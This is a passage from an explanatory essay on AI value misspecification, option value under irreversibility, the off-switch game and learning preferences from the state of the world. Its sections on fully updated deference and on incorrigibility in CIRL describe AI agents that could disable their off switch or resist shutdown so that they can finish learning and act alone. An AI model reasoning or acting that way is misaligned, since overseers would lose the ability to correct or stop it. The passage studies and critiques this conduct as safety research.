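The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is compactness, which means, loosely, that moving the world far enough in any direction is either infeasible or brings utility below any given level. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the timber example, if wildlife could fall to −10, the agent would push it there to gain a further 0.07 of timber, and the total would be −5.68. According to one of the paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviews, the theorem means roughly that the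 agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

Neth argues that compactness is too weak because it does not imply that utility falls at all. If timber and wildlife both start at 2, maximising timber raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because wildlife cannot fall below 0. Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. An agent could rescale utility to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness would then not hold, but maximising timber would still damage the wood.

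Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound in every best feasible state. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its bound is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. In the timber example, Actual Balance holds when both attributes start at 3 but not when both start at 2. So this argument for leaving things alone works only if the present state is already fairly good.

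Neth also asks when finding and maximising the true utility function is worth the cost. In the timber example, doing so yields 6.64, while maximising timber yields 4.25. If those are the only options, the manager should accept an evaluation cost of up to about 2.4. But a manager who starts at 6 can also leave the wood alone. Full evaluation then gains only 0.64, and if it costs more than that, leaving the wood alone is the best of the three options.

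Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, as designers of impact measures try to do, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the timber example, this would stop the agent at 6.58, close to the best possible. The other is for people to keep revising the proxy, which works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Neth objects that both remedies may require people to measure the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. A weaker policy is to stop as soon as things start getting worse. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but the harm may not show until later.

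A proxy can fail even if it includes everything we value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with every valued attribute but trade them off at the wrong rate. In an informal account of the work, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a restaurant's AI system values both meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some proxies of this kind, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether. These results show that such proxies exist but, as the account notes, not how likely training is to produce one.

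### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) examines how much information about the true reward function a designer would have to put into the specified one to make it safe for a very capable agent. It compares two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's values, so it will be useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second understands the world but competently maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's values, so it will rearrange the world in ways nobody wanted. The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, set between the two agents' levels of performance.

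If the agent is to stay above the threshold, then under the paper's assumptions

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the specified reward $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the average chance that a capable agent aiming for outcome $o$ achieves it, and the formula uses the outcome with the highest such chance. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an unrelated one. The last factor, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, grows as $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ approaches zero.

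The bound grows as outcomes become harder to attain because the designer cannot know in advance which ones will be attainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer would need to identify about a million safe outcomes to expect one that the agent can attain.

The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI system that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But if the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and the best chance of attaining any outcome is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or just half a megabyte. It becomes prohibitive only if unrelated rewards lead to values far closer to zero, or if outcomes are far harder to attain.

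The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about the others. People's values violate this assumption, since someone who dislikes one flood will probably dislike the next. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound may stay just as large, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Otherwise, an agent may find it much easier to reach some member of a large group than to reach any particular outcome, and the bound shrinks.

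Two further assumptions are that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then maximises it perfectly. The designer might avoid the catastrophe by continuing to correct the reward as the agent works, or by limiting the agent's capability. Marklund and colleagues prove a result about limiting capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for moving away from the policies that are best for an agent with no information. If some of these policies are in fact better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some combination of specified reward and penalty strength will do better than the uninformed policies.

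Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during training, or stop training early. Cross and colleagues also recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-rated fraction of ordinary actions. Goldilocks' Law does not specify how strong the penalty should be, and too strong a penalty prevents a capable agent from achieving most of what it could.

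## Waiting to learn before doing what cannot be undone

An agent that cannot judge its options well now may be able to judge them better later. If it does something irreversible in the meantime, the better judgement will come too late to change that decision.

Suppose the woodland manager has new figures. Clearing the wood is irreversible and yields 5 for certain. Keeping it yields 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, which is 4 on average. A manager that must make a final decision today should clear the wood.

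Suppose a survey next year will show which case holds, and clearing a year late yields 4 instead of 5 because timber prices are falling. A manager that waits will keep the wood if the survey is favourable and clear it if not, so it can expect $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4 = 6.4$. It should wait, even though clearing looks better than keeping the wood given what it knows today. If the delay reduces the yield from clearing by $d$ instead of 1, waiting is worth $7 - 0.6d$, which is more than the 5 from clearing now as long as $d$ is below about 3.3.

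Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until the agent knows more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) brought the idea into economics. Arrow and Fisher considered wild land that someone could develop now or later, while the benefits of preserving it were still uncertain. Their argument does not depend on risk aversion, and neither does the woodland example, in which the manager only compares averages.

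Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, a manager that waits without a survey can expect only 4, whether it then keeps the wood or clears it late. With the survey it can expect 6.4. The difference of 2.4 is the quasi-option value, which is more than the 1 by which clearing immediately beats waiting without a survey.

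### When waiting is worth it

The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn something in time to change the decision. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves the condition on learning for agents that plan several steps ahead. A plan that branches on later observations beats the best fixed plan only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes what it should do next.

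Irreversibility matters because the manager can clear a kept wood later but cannot restore a cleared one. Suppose it could restore the wood at a cost of $r$. It could then clear now, read the survey next year, and restore the wood if it was worth keeping. This plan is worth $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times (10 - r)$, or $7 - 0.4r$, so if restoration cost less than 1.5, clearing first would beat waiting. The manager should start with whichever option is cheaper to reverse, allowing for how likely it is to want to reverse it. With real woods that is nearly always keeping, but the argument gives no reason to prefer something just because it already exists.

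Waiting can also close options. If there is a chance $q$ that a fire destroys both the wood and its timber before the survey is done, waiting is worth only $6.4(1-q)$. When $q$ is above about 22%, the manager should clear now, and a manager that counts felling as irreversible but overlooks the fire will wait too long.

Sometimes the agent can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Suppose instead that the wood is known to be worth 5, while the pasture is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The agent cannot find out the pasture's value from a survey, but it can by clearing a tenth of the wood.

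If the trial succeeds, the manager clears the rest and ends up with 10. If it fails, the manager has lost a tenth of the wood and still has 4.5. The trial is therefore worth $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4.5 = 6.7$, compared with 5 for leaving the wood alone. Here the prospect of learning is a reason to take a small irreversible action, because a manager that refused to clear any trees permanently would never find out about the pasture.

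*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies both effects in an agent that has to move towards one of two rewards, one of which it can observe only through noise. The agent often does best to delay, especially if the rewards are hard to tell apart and waiting has little downside. But if it sees better from nearby, it can do best to approach the uncertain reward just to get a better look, even when that reward currently seems somewhat worse.

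Reflection can have option value too. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent that refines its values by splitting an option into parts and valuing each separately. The manager might give "opening the wood to visitors" a middling value, then realise that this covers both school trips and motorcycle rallies, and so be able to choose the school trips alone. The paper proves that such refinement raises expected utility, and compares the gain to option value. The gain depends on the parts still being available, so the manager has little practical use for thinking harder about the wood after clearing it.

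### Epstein's result

The irreversibility effect, as economists call it, is the principle that an agent should keep more flexibility when it has better prospects of learning. The principle is dependable for an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to clear a whole wood, provided the learning doesn't depend on the choice. It can fail when the agent chooses how much to do, as Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*.

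Suppose a village has 12 loads of standing timber to sell over two years. This year each load sells for 1. Next year, one of two sawmills will pay 1 per load and the other will go bankrupt and pay nothing. If the village can find out which mill will pay, it will get the full price for next year's timber. Otherwise, it will do best to split that timber evenly between the mills and get half price for it.

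Suppose first that the village values each year's income at the square root of the amount. It should then fell 8 loads this year if it will not learn which sawmill is sound, and 6 if it will. The prospect of learning leads it to leave more trees standing, as the irreversibility effect predicts.

Now suppose the village is so afraid of a lean year that it values each year's income $x$ at $-1/x$. Without learning, it should fell about 5 loads this year and leave 7, because it needs a large reserve to make up for the poor price. With learning, it should fell 6, because knowing where to sell lets it earn more from each remaining load, so it can leave fewer.

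Epstein's condition concerns the marginal value of flexibility, which here is what one more standing load is worth to the village, given its beliefs next year. Better information favours flexibility if this value is a convex function of those beliefs, meaning that spreading the beliefs out raises its average, and favours the less flexible choice if the function is concave. If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

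*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. It holds if information is worth more to an agent with more flexibility, but fails for agents that are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another, like the village that fears lean years. Having more timber left makes learning worth more to the village in the square-root case and less in the other case.

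### The cost of delay

Delay costs the woodland manager some timber money. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what a civilisation that could eventually settle other star systems would lose by delaying. Stars are burning out unused, and their energy could support an enormous number of lives. Every year of delay therefore loses a great deal in absolute terms, which seems like a reason to hurry.

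Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, at least for utilitarians who count all possible future lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction loses all of them. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it. Bostrom therefore reckoned that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

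One reply is that people who don't yet exist should not count in this way. Bostrom acknowledged that speed matters far more to someone who cares only about people already alive, because some of them die during any delay. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. If faster progress would have saved all of them, a year's delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worth it, instead of by a billionth.

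Waiting may also be dangerous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "state risk" for a danger that lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as being exposed to asteroids. Suppose each year of delay carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that faster progress would have prevented. Reducing some other risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about a hundred years, not 10 million.

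In his reply, "A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument" (2013), Nick Beckstead argued that changes to the course of civilisation smaller than extinction could also be permanent and matter enormously. If so, the case for taking time extends to any decision that would be very hard to reverse. But it still depends on using the time to learn something, because a civilisation that waits a century and then makes the same decision has lost time without gaining anything.

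### Asking a person

If evaluation requires human judgement, waiting to learn can mean waiting for someone's answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but does not know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

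A rational human who knows $U$ will let the robot act only if $U$ is positive. The robot's gain from deferring is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0).$$

Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while deferring is worth 6 because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The gain from deferring is therefore 4. With a rational human, this gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working because the switch gives it information.

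But people make mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth $6 - 10e$, which beats acting if $e$ is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it should defer only if the human is wrong less than 5% of the time. In this simple case, the robot should defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than its own best guess would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

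A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would make the robot less useful. In simulations, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. However, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot will remain under the supervision of an imperfectly rational human only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about that human's utility.

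They also found a problem with forcing people to choose. Someone who has to pick between two options they cannot rank may pick differently on different days. The robot will take this for irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer. A villager who can't say whether the bluebells matter more than the jobs might therefore seem less worth asking, although the hesitation is reasonable.

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the robot has. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The code is either old or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

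| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows. If the user knows only some of it, giving them more information can lead the assistant to defer less often.

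These results assume that asking carries no penalty. With the original numbers, a robot facing a rational human should ask only if the penalty is less than 4. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the most uncertain cases are not always the best ones to refer to a person, who may be no better at them. It also points out that handing over a decision is most valuable before the agent has committed itself, and may be worth less as side effects accumulate. For example, if the manager asks only after half the wood has been felled, the answer can't save those trees.

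### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Suppose a robot can discover whether $U$ is +10 or −10 either by watching people, which lowers its payoff by 0.5, or by asking, which lowers it by 1. Watching is worth 5.5 and asking is worth 5, so the robot should not ask.

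The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers only because it has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off before then, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

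This would be harmless if the agent always ended up with the right values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is certain people want the universe full of paperclips and unsure only about their favourite colour. It has a reason to ask about the colour, but if people object to the paperclips themselves, it can only treat the objection as evidence about colour. Similarly, a woodland manager that is sure only timber and birds could matter will treat a villager's plea for the lichens as evidence about birds.

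Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers gave every other goal a prior probability of zero. An AI that starts with a broad prior and can still learn more will choose cautious actions and ask permission. Russell also argued that waiting and watching is itself an action that people might object to, so the robot has a reason to ask about that too. For instance, it might be blocking a railway line. If the AI's final estimate is only slightly wrong, people may still get 99.9% of what they could have had.

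Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop deferring once it expects that further evidence isn't worth getting, even if it is still uncertain. Its remaining uncertainty then no longer affects how it behaves. Similarly, Russell points out in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that an uncertain agent that can learn nothing more about its reward function behaves as if it knew that the reward was equal to its average value.

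As Astral Codex Ten concludes, the dispute is mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no available evidence would correct. There is some reason to think it could. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. It recommends looking for systems that would shut down as long as one small, verified component worked, even if the prior was wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly builds a few safety-related utilities into the agent, so that whether it accepts correction doesn't depend only on its uncertainty.

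I think the objection is a sound argument against relying on uncertainty alone, because the designers who most need a working off switch are the ones who got the prior wrong.

### Assistance games since 2025

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, in which a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows. Until recently, researchers had solved such games only for a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$.

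An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. This caution came from poor estimates and didn't help the user. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. In tests with a simulated human, its assistant built about 27% of the house, and the human needed 158 building actions instead of 200. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. But a misplaced block in Minecraft is easy to remove, so the experiment is weak evidence of how such an assistant would treat a wood, which is hard to restore.

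An assistant can also be hard to correct for a more ordinary reason than a prior of zero. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks, with two left. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A and puts a block at the side. This fits both shapes, but it is better evidence for A, because someone who wanted B could equally well have started with the top.

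If the robot's prior for A is $b$, its posterior is $2b/(1+b)$. When $b$ is below one third, the posterior is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human instead starts with the top, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes B, so the human cannot prevent the wrong shape.

The robot goes wrong by interpreting the human as someone working alone. If it assumes that the human chooses moves partly to inform it, it can infer from a block at the side that the human wants A, because a human who wanted B would have made the other move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this assumption solves the problem in games where the human can signal every goal without any loss, if both players reason perfectly. Their proof does not cover games in which one move could signal several goals, which they leave to future work.

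*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for assistance games that the same pair plays repeatedly. In the long run, these methods guarantee about 63% of what the best pair of policies would have earned, and guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable in general.

### Learning to keep options open

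Some researchers hope to avoid having to learn all of a person's values by building AI systems that learn only narrow ones, such as which tools the person uses and which resources they want. If such a system is unsure what the person wants, keeping that person's options open would seem a natural way to help.

Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, has questioned whether keeping options open would come naturally to a narrow learner. It looks simple to people because they know roughly what the options are for. Dai compares it to a multiplication table, which is easy to extend if you understand multiplication but very hard if you have memorised each entry separately. A system might learn what price its owner puts on oak and on fencing, and still be unable to tell which options to protect when something new comes up.

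A system with a short planning horizon may also expect to do better by betting on the most likely goal. The woodland manager waited for the survey because it counted what the wood would be worth afterwards. If it had counted only this year's income, it would have cleared the wood at once.

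## What the existing world reveals about value

Evaluation cost and noisy estimates favour leaving things as they are only if existing things tend to be better than what would replace them. One reason to think they are is that people have long arranged the world to suit themselves, so what they have left in place is evidence of what they want.

### Learning from an unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot's reward function leaves out vases, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would walk straight through the vase. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, whereas someone who didn't care about it would probably have knocked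 it over by now. The robot can therefore infer that Alice wants the vase intact, even though it never saw her walk around it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices that reveal a reward function. It gives a similar example, in which a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is untrodden, people must have been avoiding it, so the robot should avoid it too.

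The algorithm of Shah and colleagues is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It describes each state by a list of features $f(s)$, such as the number of broken vases, and gives each feature a weight, so that the reward of a state is $\theta^T f(s)$. It assumes that Alice chose her past actions with probability

$$\pi(a|s,\theta) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a';\theta)}},$$

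where $Q$ is a version of the Q-value adapted to this imperfect way of choosing. Alice nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others, but she chooses almost at random between actions of similar value. For any weights $\theta$, RLSP can then calculate how likely she was to leave the world in its present state $s_0$, by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts $\tau$ that end there:

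$$p(s_0|\theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau|\theta).$$

RLSP looks for the weights that make this probability highest, with a mild preference for small weights. Broken vases get a negative weight. Carpets get a weight close to zero, because the room would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on them.

The woodland manager can reason the same way. In the original figures, clearing the wood was worth 25, and there was a 10% prior that the wood was exceptional and worth 100 instead of 10. Suppose the villagers know which kind of wood they have, and that each year they would fell an ordinary wood with probability 2% and an exceptional one with probability 0.1%. An ordinary wood then has about a 13% chance of surviving for a century, and an exceptional one about 90%. If the wood has stood for a century, the probability that it is exceptional rises from 10% to 43%, and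 the expected value of keeping it rises from 19 to about 49. This is more than the 25 from clearing it, so the manager should keep the wood without commissioning a survey.

If the villagers have had only ten years to fell the wood, the probability rises to just 12%, and the manager should still clear it. If they never had the tools or the right to fell it, its survival is not evidence.

### What RLSP could and could not infer

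Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small simulated grid worlds. In each one, the robot received a reward function, which usually left out something Alice cared about, and RLSP added the preferences it had inferred. The researchers compared RLSP with an agent that followed the given reward alone and with two agents that also penalised change. One penalised any difference from the features of the starting state. The other used relative reachability, an impact measure that penalises making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

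| Test | Given reward alone | Penalty for difference | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collecting apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full reward given | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, part of reward missing | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
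| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train test, a train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent that penalised differences from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP learned that Alice wanted the train intact and did not mind where it was on the track.

In two of the tests, the evidence favoured changing the surroundings. The apple test gave the robot no reward, but there were two apples in a basket near some apple trees, so RLSP inferred that Alice had been picking apples, and the robot picked more. In the battery test, the train needed a new battery to keep running, and Alice had already used one of her two. RLSP inferred that she cared more about the train than about the batteries, and the robot used the second one. The agents that penalised change treated using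 the battery as a side effect. Shah and colleagues were not sure that learning tasks this way is desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice sets.

RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because its survival was then no evidence of her wishes. The robot's own route passed through the vase, so the robot broke it. The robot avoided breaking the vase when it did not know where Alice had started, because it also considered starting points from which she would have had to walk around the vase.

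RLSP also needs a figure for how long Alice has been acting. If the figure is too low, RLSP can infer little from the present state, because one or two actions could have served many goals. If it is too high, RLSP still learns what to avoid but becomes worse at learning tasks, because picking only two apples in a hundred steps, for example, suggests that Alice doesn't want apples very much.

RLSP makes some unrealistic assumptions. It needs a complete model of how the world works and a list of features written by hand, and it has to consider every possible past. It also assumes that the present state results from a person's choices. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the oxygen is there in spite of what they do, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

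### Simulating the past in larger worlds

Deep RLSP, introduced in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), removes the need to list every possible past. It learns its own features and trains one model to infer what the person just did and another to infer the state of the world before that. It simulates backwards from the present state and then forwards again, using the behaviour implied by its current estimate of the reward. If the forward simulations break a vase that is intact in the present state, Deep RLSP lowers the reward for broken vases. It repeats the process until the backward and forward simulations match.

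Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots. They trained a robot on a known reward, gave Deep RLSP between 1 and 50 snapshots of the trained robot, and checked how well it could recover the behaviour. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance in much the same way, although it sometimes fell over.

They also tried a simpler method that rewarded the robot for staying similar to the snapshot and ignored how it had got there. For running backwards, this method scored 12,443 from one snapshot, while Deep RLSP scored 5,730 and a robot trained on the true reward scored 13,361. Each snapshot includes the speed of the joints, so staying similar to it means continuing to run. But the simpler method scored only 6 out of 1,000 at balancing a pole, where Deep RLSP scored 303, and it did not come close to imitating the front-leg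 balance. How well preserving the present state substitutes for working out why it is that way therefore depends heavily on the task.

Real surroundings are less reliable evidence than the snapshots, which came from a robot that was already good at its task. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, so the mess reveals little about how clean he would like it to be. They also point out that in any realistic setting many people act at once, each limited by what the others do. If a landlord kept the villagers out of the wood for most of the century so that he could shoot pheasants there, the wood's survival is mainly evidence of what the landlord wanted.

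### Baseline value and orthogonal value

In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a blog post about the vase algorithm, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) observed that people want chores done because they want their houses to be different, but most of the ways a house could be different are not very desirable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) express a similar idea mathematically in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, using two reference values to measure how badly an AI agent has done.

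The first is baseline value, which is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. Let $H^\emptyset$ be the sequence of states that would follow in that case, and $r^*_\gamma$ the true discounted return. Baseline value is then

$$V^\emptyset = E[r^*_\gamma(H^\emptyset)].$$

An agent that does worse than this has done harm. The definition of catastrophe also needs a scale, because few people would call a minor harm, such as a robot knocking over a vase, a catastrophe.

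Orthogonal value provides the other end of the scale. It is the expected return of a sequence of states $H^\perp$ that has nothing to do with what people want:

$$V^\perp = E[r^*_\gamma(H^\perp)].$$

Two conditions define $H^\perp$. It is statistically independent of the true reward, and it has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

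$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

For example, if baseline value is 100 and orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves 99 is at most 0.01-catastrophic and one that achieves 10 is 0.9-catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues considered several other reference values, including the best and worst possible results. A result that falls short of the best possible one may still leave people better off than before. The worst possible result is what a malicious agent would aim for, whereas the usual worry about AI is that an agent will cause harm while pursuing something else. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but much less bad than deliberately torturing them.

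In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues instead used the value achieved by a capable agent with an unrelated reward function. They now consider that definition a mistake, because it depends on what such an agent would achieve in a particular environment.

The expected values are averages over the uncertainty the designer has before starting the design work. Part of this is ordinary uncertainty about the facts. The rest, which Marklund and colleagues call specification uncertainty, is about what a full description of the designer's preferences would contain. They assume that the designer could write this description given enough time but hasn't yet, which makes the designer's values costly to evaluate.

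### Why the default carries information

Baseline value is usually higher than orthogonal value because the default depends on what people want. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons: people have already improved the world by their own standards, they will go on improving it if nobody deploys the agent, and evolution has fitted their preferences to the world they live in. The third reason accounts for the oxygen that RLSP could not explain, and for much of the value of a wild wood, which nobody designed but which people may have evolved to like.

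Their mathematical example is a square grid of 48 by 48 cells, with opposite edges joined. Each cell is a state of the world. Someone picks a best cell $S^+$ and a worst cell $S^-$ at random, and the reward of a cell $s$ is

$$r^*(s) = e^{-d(S^+,s)^2/2\sigma^2} - e^{-d(S^-,s)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between two cells and $\sigma$ is 5. A cell near $S^+$ has a reward of about 1, a cell near $S^-$ about −1, and most other cells about 0.

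The world starts fairly near $S^+$ because of what people have done. If nobody deploys an agent, the world moves one step closer with probability 0.8 each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, baseline value is about 7.8. Orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a cell chosen without knowing $S^+$ or $S^-$ is as likely to be near one as the other.

Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from the improvements people go on to make. An agent that froze the world as it found it would achieve 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic because it loses nearly half of the 7.8. The default includes people's freedom to go on changing things, so an agent that preserved every existing object but stopped people from building anything new would be far from the default.

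The example shows how much an agent can lose by acting without regard to people's preferences when the world already suits them fairly well. It doesn't prove that the default is good, because Marklund and colleagues chose a starting state near $S^+$. They acknowledge that baseline value would be negative if the world started near $S^-$ and people tended to make it worse, but they consider such cases contrived.

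### A city in Minecraft

Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft to argue that orthogonal value is also bad in an intuitive sense. A player has spent a long time building a city and may now deploy an AI assistant to help. The world contains a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block, counting air. One very simple distribution, which a short line of Python can describe, gives every arrangement of blocks the same probability. A random draw from it would be a jumble with no houses or parks, so the city would be lost. The city would also be lost under another simple distribution, which puts all its probability on a world filled with air.

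To produce a good city reliably, a program would have to describe something about good cities, and Marklund and colleagues think a program this short is very unlikely to do so. A similar argument suggests that orthogonal value is much better than the worst possible value. If the player has a phobia of spiders, the worst city might be one where every building looks like a giant spider, and a jumble of blocks is very unlikely to contain any such buildings.

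This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the player's ideal city is the shortest thing to write. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological, but they leave open whether there is a deeper reason why very simple states are rarely desirable.

The comparison is between the default and an arbitrary state of the world, not the result of a typical change. In the 48-by-48 grid, jumping to a random cell loses, on average, everything that people have achieved. But from most starting cells, two of the four steps lead closer to $S^+$ and two lead away, so a single random step is about as likely to help as to harm. The changes people propose are also not random, because someone usually expects to benefit from them. A plan to widen a path through the wood may well be better than leaving the path alone, even though nearly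 every rearrangement of the valley's soil and timber would be rubble. So the premise is most plausible for large changes that nobody chose with human preferences in mind.

### Fragile values

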